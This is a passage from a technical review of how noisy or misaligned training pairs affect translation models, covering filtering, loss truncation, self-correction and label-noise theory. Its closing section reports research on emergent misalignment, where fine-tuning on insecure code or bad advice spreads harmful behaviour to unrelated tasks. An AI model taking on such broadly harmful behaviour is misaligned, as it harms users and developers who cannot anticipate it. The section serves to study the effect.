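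Simple rules repaired much of this. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates raised chrF++, the score based on characters and words, by up to 18.6 points for XLM-R, 11.8 for LaBSE and 2.9 for LASER3. Dropping sentences of fewer than five words raised it by up to 15.3 points, and a strict language check by up to 13.6. These are the largest gains, and the length rule added only about one point or less for Sinhala–Tamil. The training set always had 100,000 pairs, so another pair replaced each one that a rule removed. The gains would be smaller if there were no spare pairs to use as replacements.

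### Pairs that share part of their meaning

*There's no Data Like Better Data* (2023) compared quality-estimation models such as COMET with older filters. It found that the models were better at spotting small translation errors and grammatical mistakes but worse at spotting untranslated sentences, so they work best on data that other filters have already cleaned.

Another common tool is Bicleaner AI, a classifier that estimates how likely two sentences are to be translations of each other. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) uses a multilingual version that can handle language pairs it wasn't trained on.

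Meng and colleagues tested COMET, LASER, Bicleaner and XLM-R on 2,000 good German–English pairs mixed with 2,000 bad ones. They set each filter's threshold to reject half of the pairs. When the bad pairs were made by random shuffling, LASER classified 76% of the pairs correctly, so 24% of the pairs it kept were mismatched and it discarded 24% of the good pairs. When the false targets shared part of the source's meaning, all four filters performed about as well as random guessing.

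The second test is harder than it needs to be for LASER and COMET, because Meng and colleagues used those two models to choose the false targets. But Bicleaner and XLM-R, which weren't used to choose the targets, failed too. A filter that can't tell good pairs from bad ones removes both at the same rate, so the noise rate stays the same and the model has less data to learn from.

### Filtering and rewriting with language models

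Recent projects combine older filters with large language models. *MERIT* (2026) uses a language model's score alongside statistics on length, punctuation, digits and variety of words. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) filters machine-translated instructions and answers. A model with 70 billion parameters rates each translation for fluency, accuracy, idiom, terminology and format, and the filter keeps only examples with full marks on all five. A second check tests whether the translated answer still fits the translated question.

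A language model can also repair a pair instead of deleting it. *Ancient Greek to Modern Greek Machine Translation* (2026) first tuned an embedding network on 1,000 sentence pairs aligned by hand. It then used a language model to find and fix the remaining misalignments, which were common where the translator had split, merged or freely reworded sentences. People who checked 150 of the resulting pairs judged about 95% of them correct. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 90% to 98%, and there is no comparable figure from before the repair.

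The language model can also write new targets. *Scaling Low-Resource MT via Synthetic Data Generation with LLMs* (2025) does this with GPT-4o, whose translations sometimes contain errors and hallucinations. The researchers remove sentences that fail a language check, but a fluent hallucination in the right language would pass it. Language models also surround translations with unwanted text, and *TransClean* (2026) studies this in the output of 12 models for 22 language pairs.

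*ReMova* (Pilinka, Kliujeŭ and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest recent test of filtering. It fine-tuned three models for English-to-Belarusian translation, once on cleaned data and once on the same amount of uncleaned data from the same sources. Cleaning raised BLEU by 2.0 points for NLLB, a dedicated translation model, and by 3.6 and 4.4 points for two language models. For TranslateGemma, one of the language models, fine-tuning on uncleaned data lowered the COMET score from 89.6 to 87.3, while fine-tuning on cleaned data raised it to 90.0.

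This seems to conflict with *Just Go Parallel*, which found little benefit from filtering in most directions. But besides removing bad pairs, Pilinka and colleagues' programs corrected spelling and filtered out texts in an alternative Belarusian spelling. The test set uses the standard spelling, so part of the gain may come from a better match with the test.

### Ignoring suspicious tokens during training

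Because no filter catches every bad pair, some researchers change how the model learns from the pairs that remain. *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) starts from the observation that faulty targets tend to be improbable. Kang and Hashimoto read 300 news headlines from Gigaword, a summarisation dataset, and found that 35% contained facts missing from their articles. The average loss was 34.3 on those headlines and 20.5 on the others.

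Their method first trains the model normally for a while, because early losses say little about quality. It then keeps track of recent losses and skips the examples with the highest ones. The loss becomes

L = − log p(y|x) if − log p(y|x) < q, and 0 otherwise

where q is the value that a fraction c of recent losses exceed. For the headlines they set c to 0.6, so the model ignored 60% of the examples.

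Crowd workers rated how much of each headline's information came from the article. Headlines from the truncated model scored 3.79, human headlines 3.63, and headlines from an ordinary model with beam search 3.51. The truncated model had an extra advantage because its headlines came from the most probable tenth of its samples, which also made them much less varied.

The method in *Error Norm Truncation* works on single tokens and considers what the model expected instead. If p is the vector of the model's probabilities for all tokens and e is a vector with 1 for the target token and 0 elsewhere, the error norm is

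‖p − e‖ = √( (1 − p_target)² + Σ p_k² )

with the sum running over all other tokens k. The method sets a token's loss to zero if its error norm exceeds a threshold.

In Meng and colleagues' misaligned pair, the German has Edinburgh where the English has Amsterdam. If the model gives "Edinburgh" a probability of 0.90 and "Amsterdam" 0.02, the loss on "Amsterdam" is 3.9 and its error norm is 1.33, close to the maximum of √2 (about 1.41). Suppose the correct word "charming" also has a probability of 0.02, because the model spreads the rest evenly over 14 similar adjectives. The loss is again 3.9, but the error norm is only 1.01. Token-level loss truncation can't distinguish the two words, but a threshold of 1.2 on the error norm removes only "Amsterdam".

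*Error Norm Truncation* also tried both methods in the English–French test on copied pairs described earlier, with amounts given relative to the clean data.

| Training method | 10% copies | 30% copies | 50% copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.9 | 30.6 | 28.6 |
| Loss truncation | 33.2 | 31.5 | 29.4 |
| Error-norm truncation | 33.3 | 33.3 | 32.4 |

Error-norm truncation recovered almost half of the lost BLEU points at the highest level, but both methods did worse than no remedy at the lowest. Loss truncation may help so little because copies are no longer improbable once the model has learned to copy. In the earlier example, a 20-token copy has a total loss of 4.8 and a translation has 5.8, so loss truncation would remove the translation first.

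### Correcting tokens instead of ignoring them

Meng and colleagues object that truncation throws away useful tokens and relies on the model's judgement too early. Their method, self-correction, mixes the training target with the model's own prediction. The new target for each token is

ē = (1 − λ) e + λ p

and the weight λ grows during training:

λ = (1 − H(p)) / (1 + exp(−6 (t/T − 0.6)))

Here t/T is the fraction of training completed, and H(p) is the entropy of the prediction, which is low when the model is confident. The example below assumes that H(p) lies between 0 and 1. The method also sharpens p before mixing it in, which makes the most probable token even more probable.

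Without sharpening, and with an entropy of 0.1 for the "Amsterdam" token, λ is 0.04 after a tenth of the training, so the target is 96% "Amsterdam" and 4% "Edinburgh". At the end of training, λ is 0.83 and the target is 19% "Amsterdam" and 74% "Edinburgh". If the update treats the mixed target as a constant, the gradient from the wrong token is by then about a sixth as large as in ordinary training.

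The next table compares the remedies on artificially misaligned pairs whose two sides share part of their meaning. The first four score columns use false targets chosen with LASER, and the last uses ones chosen with COMET.

| Remedy | German–English, 10% | 30% | 50% | English–Sinhala, 50% | English–Sinhala, 50% (COMET) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0 | 31.7 | 30.5 | 18.0 | 14.2 |
| LASER filter | 33.2 | 31.4 | 30.0 | 17.0 | 16.3 |
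| COMET filter | 32.9 | 31.5 | 30.4 | 17.6 | 13.8 |
| Loss truncation | 33.1 | 31.4 | 30.7 | 17.9 | 14.2 |
| Error-norm truncation | 33.0 | 31.9 | 31.0 | 18.2 | 14.3 |
| Self-correction | 33.5 | 32.3 | 31.4 | 20.2 | 16.2 |
| Training on the clean pairs alone | 33.3 | 32.7 | 32.0 | 20.8 | 20.8 |

Self-correction scored best in all but one column. With half of the German–English pairs misaligned, it recovered 0.9 of the 1.5 points lost to the noise. It recovered most of the loss in one Sinhala test but less than a third in the other. At 10% noise, it scored slightly above the model trained on clean pairs alone. The model may have learned something from the correct parts of the bad pairs, or softer targets may help in general.

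Truncation may have been at a disadvantage at high noise rates, because Meng and colleagues let it ignore at most 20% of the data. Their significance tests account for the choice of test sentences, but not for random variation between training runs.

### Hard tokens look like wrong ones

All three training methods treat a confident disagreement between the model and the target as a sign that the target is wrong, but sometimes the target is right and the model has more to learn. In one clean pair that Meng and colleagues examined, the German means roughly "continue to follow the subject with great attention", and the English reference is "continue to closely monitor developments". The translation is good, but the words "closely", "monitor" and "developments" all had error norms above 1.35. Misaligned tokens averaged 1.13, so a threshold low enough to catch most of them would also remove these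 three words.

Good free translations are the most likely to be affected, since their wording is the hardest to predict. Models trained this way might translate more literally, but neither group measured this. Kang and Hashimoto acknowledge that their method similarly biases the model towards headlines that are easy to predict.

The problem is worse when the model is weak. Meng and colleagues trained an English–Sinhala model on 210,000 web pairs. An earlier audit suggests that 62% of these pairs are misaligned. Both kinds of truncation lowered BLEU from 7.0 to 6.0, probably because the model was too inaccurate to separate good data from bad. Self-correction raised it to 7.8.

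### Teaching a finished model to avoid hallucinations

Preference tuning shows a trained model two translations of the same source and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* applies this to ALMA-7B-R, a translation model based on Llama-2. The researchers had the model translate millions of English news sentences into five languages. They flagged likely hallucinations using BLASER, a model that scores how close a translation is in meaning to its source. For each one, they sampled 40 alternatives from the translation model and kept the one closest to the source, as long as BLASER didn't flag it too.

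For a source x with good translation y⁺ and hallucination y⁻, the core of the loss is

L = − log σ( β log [p(y⁺|x) / p(y⁻|x)] ) − log p(y⁺|x)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β is a constant. The first term widens the gap between the two translations, and the second is the ordinary loss on the good one.

Tuning lowered the share of hallucinated translations from 0.127% to 0.005% on half a million new sentences per language. In French, Italian and Spanish, which were not used in tuning, the rate fell from 0.273% to 0.030%. General quality dropped by one COMET point, but mixing in other preference data recovered most of that loss.

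Both parts of the loss were necessary. Training on the good translations alone lowered the rate only to 0.078%. With the first term alone, the rate rose to 3.6%, almost entirely because of 83,836 hallucinations in Russian. This can happen because a model can widen the gap between the good translation and the hallucination by making both less probable, as long as the hallucination's probability falls more.

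BLASER scores were used both to choose the training examples and to measure the result, so the model may partly have learned to avoid what BLASER detects. But native speakers confirmed severe errors in 97% of the flagged Chinese translations and 87% of the German ones, and a separate count of repeated phrases also improved. With a stricter threshold that also flags milder errors, the measured hallucination rate fell by about 75% instead of 96%. The method also needs a large number of sentences when a model rarely hallucinates, since ten million sentences yielded only 673 German hallucinations to learn from.

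### Detecting a hallucination and translating again

A system can also repair the model's outputs without changing the model, as the copying penalty and the rule against copy-like outputs do for copies. To repair hallucinations, it must first detect them. Guerreiro and colleagues did this using the model's average log-probability per token, then corrected most of the flagged errors by generating several new translations and choosing the best.

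In that work, COMET's reference-free version missed almost all of the fully detached hallucinations when used as a detector. But its scores worked well for choosing among the new translations, better than the translation model's own probability did. The researchers suspect that such quality models were trained on too few terrible translations to rank them properly.

In the preference-tuning study, sampling 40 new translations from ALMA-7B-R and keeping the one closest to the source removed 99.6% of the flagged hallucinations. Retranslating with NLLB instead removed 96.5%, even though NLLB hallucinates about 14 times as often as ALMA-7B-R. The two models mostly fail on different sentences, so even a weaker model can serve as a backup. Across all outputs, retranslation left 0.002% hallucinated, slightly better than the 0.005% after preference tuning. But retranslation requires running the detector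 on every translation, and users must wait for a second attempt when it flags one.

Retranslation also works least well on fully detached outputs, the kind most likely to come from the training data. Both methods need a detector that works in the language being translated, and the small languages with the dirtiest data are the least likely to have one.

### What filtering costs

Filtering that helps with a large corpus can hurt with a small one. Meng and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 20% of pairs from seven web collections, scoring them once with LASER and once with COMET. For the three languages with five million pairs each, five of the six results improved. For Belarusian, Sinhala, Swahili and Khmer, which had between 60,000 and 1.1 million pairs, all eight results got worse, by 0.1 to 0.5 BLEU points.

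Chaudhary and colleagues found the opposite for Nepali and Sinhala, where keeping less data gave better translations. Their data came from a raw crawl full of obvious faults that a filter can find. Meng and colleagues used published collections, in which the remaining bad pairs are harder to tell from good ones. Strict filtering therefore makes sense for raw data, but a second round may remove too many good pairs when a language has few to begin with.

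A single threshold can also remove most of one kind of text. Subtitles often shorten what the speaker says, and they get low BLASER scores even when they are faithful. Pilinka and colleagues found that one threshold for all sources would have discarded most of their subtitle-style pairs, and with them most of the spoken language. They set a lower threshold for subtitles than for web pages or Wikipedia.

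Rules that reject copies can also remove useful pairs with many names. *Error Norm Truncation* quotes a training pair whose source is a list of programs such as Adobe Acrobat and Microsoft Word, and whose German target is the same list with one extra program. Chaudhary and colleagues rejected any pair with an overlap of at least 60%. Their rule would remove this pair, but it would also remove a correct version, since product names stay the same in German. Currey and colleagues showed that copied text in the target language helps models keep names intact, so deleting every pair that looks like a copy might make models worse at preserving names. The filtering experiments report only general quality scores, which would barely change if this happened. A developer can check for it by counting how many names and numbers are preserved in translation before and after filtering.

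## What do these failures show about how models generalise from imperfect data?

A network can learn to recognise handwritten digits from a training set with 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. Yet Ott and colleagues' small translation model lost 3.3 BLEU points when just 1% of its training pairs were copies. The number of errors matters less than whether they are consistent with one another and whether the model can predict from the input when they will occur.

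### Learning from mostly wrong labels

The digit result comes from *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017), which studied image classifiers, models that pick one label from a fixed list. The researchers kept every correctly labelled image and added images with random labels. With 100 random labels per correct one, a small network still classified 91% of the test digits correctly. With ten, a larger network reached 85% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With five, another network reached 70% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, when a prediction counted as correct if the true label was among the network's five best guesses.

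Networks can learn wrong labels, so inability does not explain why these networks resisted them. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and left the network and its settings unchanged. The network learned all of the labels but classified only 9.8% of test images correctly, about the same as guessing. Trained on the true labels, it classified 86% correctly. On ImageNet, a network learned 95% of a million random labels.

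A network that can memorise all its training data often learns the general pattern anyway. Researchers are still discussing why, for example in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026).

When Zhang and colleagues replaced some correct labels with random ones, test accuracy fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. Rolnick and colleagues instead added wrong labels without removing correct ones, and found that losing correct examples does more harm than gaining wrong ones. Meng and colleagues' translation tests only partly support this, because their split of the BLEU loss shows that the noise itself often did as much harm as the missing data.

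### Why scattered errors do little harm

Suppose a share s of the training pairs is bad. For an input x, let C(y|x) be the probability of target y among the good pairs and B(y|x) its probability among the bad ones. The training targets then follow the mixture

P(y|x) = (1 − s) · C(y|x) + s · B(y|x)

If the model gives target y the probability q(y|x), its average cross-entropy loss on this input is

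L = − Σ P log q = − Σ P log P + Σ P log(P/q)

where the sums run over all possible targets. The model can't change − Σ P log P, which depends only on the data. The remaining term is never negative, and it is zero only if q equals P. The best prediction is therefore the mixture itself, errors included.

The model's output then depends on how the errors are spread. The table gives the mixture for four made-up cases. The translation examples assume 1,000 equally likely good translations.

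| Training data | Most probable good output | Most probable bad output |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, half the labels wrong, spread over nine other digits | 0.5 | 0.056 |
| Digits, half the labels wrong, always the same other digit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Translation, half the targets unrelated, spread over a million sentences | 0.0005 | 0.0000005 |
| Translation, 1% copies of the source | 0.00099 | 0.01 |

Unrelated targets spread probability over so many outputs that none becomes nearly as likely as a good translation, even when these targets make up half the data. Copying concentrates probability on a single output for each source sentence. A consistent error must make up about half the data to become more likely than the right answer in the digit example, but only about 0.1% in the translation example, where the good translations share the remaining probability.

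For a classifier with K labels, the limit is easy to work out. If a share p of the labels is wrong and the errors are spread evenly, each wrong label has probability p/(K − 1), so the right one stays ahead as long as

p < (K − 1)/K

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that, given enough data, certain deep classifiers reach the best possible accuracy when the share of wrong labels is below this limit. With ten digits the limit is 90%. In the noisiest digit experiment, some random labels were right by chance, so about 89% of all labels were wrong. The right label made up 10.9% of the total and each wrong one 9.9%.

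### Consistent errors in classifiers

If the mix of correct and incorrect labels determines what a classifier learns, a consistent error should do little damage until it is nearly as common as the right answer. Rolnick and colleagues tested this on digits with 20 noisy labels per correct one, making some wrong labels more common than others. Accuracy stayed close to what it was with evenly spread errors unless the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one.

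In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) similarly compare random label errors with errors that depend on the true class. With ordinary training and noise in 40% of the labels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.9% with random errors and 80.1% with class-dependent ones. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the figures were 48.2% and 42.7%. With noise in 20% of the labels, class-dependent errors did slightly less harm than random ones. A consistent error therefore does harm only if it becomes more probable than the best correct answer, which happens much more easily in translation.

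### Why noisy data needs larger batches

Training moves the weights in small steps, and a single wrong label can push them in a bad direction. These errors cancel only when training averages over enough of them. With 100 randomly labelled images for each correctly labelled one, only one or two images in a batch of 128 come from the correctly labelled set.

Rolnick and colleagues found that larger batches made their digit classifier more robust to random labels. When they simulated an infinitely large batch by training with the exact average of the loss over all random labels, accuracy did not fall as the noise increased. Averaged this way, the noise pushes all classes towards equal probability, so it weakens the useful signal without favouring any wrong class. This explanation fits Peng and Jin's language models, which needed batches twelve times as large when half of their data was random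 tokens.

The model also needs more good data when the signal is weaker. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, the network needed about 2,000 correctly labelled images when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were 50. Nobody seems to have tested whether larger batches also reduce copying in a translation model.

### Do language models follow the mixture?

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested scattered and consistent errors in text. He trained language models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data, the errors were random. In the other, the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed the same false rule. He then measured

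share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrongᵢ))

where the sum runs over every wrong solution that his program could have written for the problem. A model that matches the mixture has a share of 50% in both versions.

With a consistent false rule, the share was 48.8% in a model with 86 million parameters, and differences in length between the solutions caused the small gap. With random errors, the share was 59.0%. The model therefore favoured the correct solution somewhat more than its proportion in the training data when the errors had no pattern.

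The advantage of correct solutions is much smaller than the usual test suggests. Most studies compare the correct solution with a single wrong one, and by that measure the same model preferred the correct solution in 87% of cases. But if the wrong half of the data is divided evenly among ten solutions, each has a probability of only 5%, compared with 50% for the correct one, so a model that merely reproduces the frequencies prefers the correct solution in every such comparison.

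Random errors also did less harm than the false rule when the model wrote its own solutions. With greedy search, the model trained on random errors solved 52.8% of new problems, and the one trained on the false rule solved 35.5%. In a smaller model, with 12 million parameters, the figures were 46.7% and 31.7%, although its share indicated no preference for correct solutions.

Krestnikov also made the errors partly predictable. In models with 474 million parameters, the share was 54.9% when the wrong solution was random and 43.4% when a digit in the problem determined which wrong solution appeared. This supports the idea that models pick up errors they can predict. But the correct solution was still more probable in the data than the particular wrong one, and he can't tell whether the models moved towards the false rule or just became less sure of the correct answer.

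His results don't show why models favour the correct solution over some false rules. One perfectly consistent false rule altered only the first multiplication in each problem, yet the correct solution still had a share of 55.6%. He also withdrew an earlier claim that models favour the truth because it is simpler to store. When he changed a false rule so that it required more stored numbers, the correct solution's share did not rise.

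### Where the mixture fails

The derivation describes a model that learns from endless new examples. On a finite training set, a network can get a lower loss than it would by predicting the mixture if it memorises individual targets, as Zhang and colleagues showed with random labels. Raunak and colleagues' 21 repeated bad pairs are the clearest case of this in translation.

Even when models don't memorise their training examples, they match the mixture of good and bad data only roughly. Ott and colleagues' models gave some probability to partial copies, which their training data did not contain. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, swapping 40% of the sentiment labels lowered Qwen2's accuracy from 94% to 58%. With only two labels, every swapped example has the same wrong answer, so the correct label leads by just 60% to 40%. But a model that matched this mixture would still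 favour the correct label and lose almost no accuracy.

The largest mismatch between training data and outputs involves language. When half of the targets in Khayrallah and Koehn's training data were French, only 6.7% of the outputs were. The share of bad pairs has to depend on the input to explain this difference.

### Faults that stay with recognisable inputs

The comparison of shares and counts suggested that what matters is the share of bad pairs among inputs the model treats as alike. If it can recognise some feature f in the input, such as a topic, a language or a rare phrase, that share is

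s(f) = s · P(f|bad) / (s · P(f|bad) + (1 − s) · P(f|good))

If 12% of the training pairs are bad, and an input feature occurs in all of them but in only 0.1% of the good ones, then 99% of the pairs with that feature are bad, and none of the pairs without it are. If the feature is equally common in both groups, the model can't use it to distinguish bad pairs from good ones, and 12% of pairs are bad whether or not they have the feature.

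Rolnick and colleagues tested this principle by adding randomly labelled images to the training data of a CIFAR-10 classifier. They tried images from CIFAR-10 itself, images from CIFAR-100, and white noise. The CIFAR-100 images did about half as much harm as the CIFAR-10 ones, and the white noise did no harm, however much they added. The labels were equally random in all three cases, so the harm depended on how closely the bad inputs resembled the good ones.

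The same seems to happen when language models learn from plain text. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models of GPT-2's size on web text mixed with sequences of random tokens in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*. The loss on clean text rose by 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise. Their mathematical explanation assumes that no passage of noise could also be the beginning of a clean text. Under this assumption, a model can learn what follows random tokens without changing what it predicts after ordinary words.

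One test of this theory's predictions used noise that is easier to learn, made mostly from a narrow range of tokens. The model learned this noise better than fully random noise, yet its loss on clean text was lower than with the random noise. An error that a model can learn is therefore not always more harmful, and it can be harmless if it follows inputs that never occur in normal use.

Noise may still do damage that doesn't show up in the loss on clean text. Ru and colleagues used the models' internal vectors for text classification. With a simple linear classifier, average accuracy was 71.2% after training without noise and 69.8% after training with the easily learned noise. Fully random tokens caused no such drop, and the difference disappeared with a slightly more complex classifier.

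Several results in translation fit the principle. The French targets had sources from a different kind of text. In the experiment by Raunak and colleagues, all the bad sources came from the news collection, while the ordinary test used talks. Souly and colleagues found that a rare phrase made a model switch to German, but a similar-looking phrase did not. Copied pairs have no distinctive text type or phrase to mark them.

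The damage from bad training pairs is never fully confined to those pairs, and how far it spreads depends on which inputs the model treats as similar. When Kaplan and colleagues trained a model on invented places with realistic names, its answers about real places got worse, but invented places with random codes as names did little harm. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on word-by-word translations into German, it translated literally in other directions as well. Every pair had the same fault, so the model had no evidence that the fault was specific to German.

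The principle also implies, though this remains untested, that if all the copied pairs came from medical leaflets, a model should copy medical text and translate news normally. Neither Khayrallah and Koehn's copies nor Ott and colleagues' artificial ones had a similar feature that the model could use to predict when to copy.

### Common patterns first, exceptions later

The effect of bad data also depends on the stage of training. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers on data with 20% to 80% random labels. Accuracy on new images peaked before the networks had learned most of the training labels, then fell as they memorised the wrong ones. Randomly switching off parts of a network during training slowed memorisation of random labels but had little effect on learning from real ones.

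Liu and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels replaced at random. It first predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images and only later predicted the wrong labels it had been given.

They proved that the same thing happens in a simple linear classifier with two classes. The training signal from each example is proportional to the model's error on it. Suppose 60% of the labels are right. At the start, the model gives each class a probability of 0.5, so the correct labels contribute 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 to the signal and the wrong ones contribute 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 in the opposite direction, which moves the model towards the true pattern. When it gives the true class a probability of 0.6, both contributions are 0.24 and the general pattern can't reduce the loss any further.

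This balance point is the mixture, and the model can improve on it only by memorising, that is, by using details that distinguish one example from another. Liu and colleagues' proof requires inputs with almost as many dimensions as there are examples, so that there are enough of these details.

They also used this order to prevent the damage, by adding a term to the loss that keeps the model close to a running average of its own earlier predictions. With 40% random labels, accuracy rose from 81.9% to 89.2%. Meng and colleagues' self-correction applies a similar idea to translation, mixing the model's prediction into the target.

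There is less evidence about when text generation models learn wrong targets during training. The closest parallel is Kaplan and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, in which accuracy on known facts rose at first, then fell as the model learned the unknown ones. Interference between similar names seems to explain much of the fall, though. Raunak and colleagues tested translation models after training, so we can't tell from their results whether the models learned the wrong targets late.

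Copied pairs don't fit the simplest version of this account. Copying is an easier rule than translating, so a model that learns simple patterns first should copy first. The model in *Copy First, Translate Later* did, but Khayrallah and Koehn's models began by translating and copied later. Good pairs far outnumbered copies in most of their mixtures, so a pattern's frequency may matter as much as its simplicity. Beam search may also have hidden early copying, so measuring the probability of each copied word throughout training would show when copying begins.

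The number of passes through the data also differs. Arpit and colleagues trained some of their networks for 1,000 passes, which leaves plenty of time to memorise. Large language models see much of their text only a few times, so training may end before most isolated errors have any effect. Repeated errors can still have an effect because the model sees them many times even in a few passes.

Earlier training may also affect how well a model copes with noisy data. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) trained small language models on structured artificial sequences, then on noisy web text. These models reached a lower loss than models without the first stage. The benefit grew with the amount of noise and appeared with three kinds of corruption, including shuffled tokens. A first stage on random sequences hardly helped, so the extra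 training alone does not explain the benefit.

### Why a good learner sometimes has to memorise

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a model that never memorised anything would be less accurate, even if memorising does harm. Real data contains many rare kinds of example, such as an unusual bird seen from an unusual angle, and a training set often has just one of each. Some of these kinds will come up again and others won't. The learner can't tell which from a single example, so it does best by memorising them all.

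Feldman puts a number on the cost of not doing so. For a classifier,

err ≥ opt + τ₁ · E[m]

where err is its expected error rate, opt is the lowest rate any method could reach, and E[m] is the expected number of once-only training examples that it gets wrong. The factor τ₁ is the average frequency of a kind that has occurred exactly once in the training data.

In his example, 50,000 training examples come from 50,000 kinds, and the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones of their kind, and τ₁ is about 0.47/50,000. A classifier that guesses at random among ten classes for these examples gets nine tenths of them wrong. This adds about 0.47 × 0.17 × 0.9, or 7 percentage points, to a best possible error rate of 15%.

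The argument extends to wrong labels. The learner should memorise a rare example that may be mislabelled, provided its given label is still the most likely one. The benefit is proportional to how much more likely that label is than the alternatives, so it is small when the label is doubtful. If the training data has many similar examples with correct labels, memorising one whose label differs from theirs has no benefit and can do harm.

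For translation, this suggests that a model trained on a large corpus can easily learn to ignore a misaligned hotel review, because the corpus also contains thousands of correctly aligned ones. In a language with little training data, a misaligned pair may be the only example of its kind, so the model has no basis for treating it differently from a good one. This would help explain why methods that skip improbable targets made Meng and colleagues' English–Sinhala model worse.

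But researchers have hardly tested the theory on text generation. Raunak and colleagues used it to explain why sentences with high memorisation values are fragile, but *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) points out that they assumed the theory holds in translation without checking. That paper describes its own tests as the first on language tasks. A 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, says it is unclear how well the theory's assumptions fit typical datasets, and notes that memorising may hurt when the noise rate is high.

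Feldman's classifier also has either learned the label of a rare example or not, whereas a translation model can build a rare sentence from familiar parts. Some of those parts could still come from memorised examples. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare cases can help a model handle new combinations of them.

### Narrow training with wide effects

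Fine-tuning a language model on bad answers in one narrow area can change its behaviour in many others. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means harmful or unwanted behaviour, not wrongly matched pairs. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 in models fine-tuned to write insecure computer code. As when literal translation spreads from German to other languages, the bad examples share a fault that the model can apply elsewhere. But the fault spreads much further here, because it affects tasks that the fine-tuning data never covered, while a translation model trained on bad pairs still fails only at translation. Diluting the bad answers seems to help less than one might expect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) mixed ordinary conversations into bad financial, medical or sports advice, and in some cases this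 reduced the wider effect only slightly. The subject of the advice mattered far more than the dilution. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more topics made the effect stronger, though only one model was involved. One possible reason is that a narrow rule can't explain bad answers on many topics, so the simplest rule that fits is a general habit. The effect is uneven, and in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used the model's internal state before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would bring it out. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as contested. Some researchers think that fine-tuning strengthens a harmful persona already present in the model, while others point to the intent that the data implies or to the training process itself.
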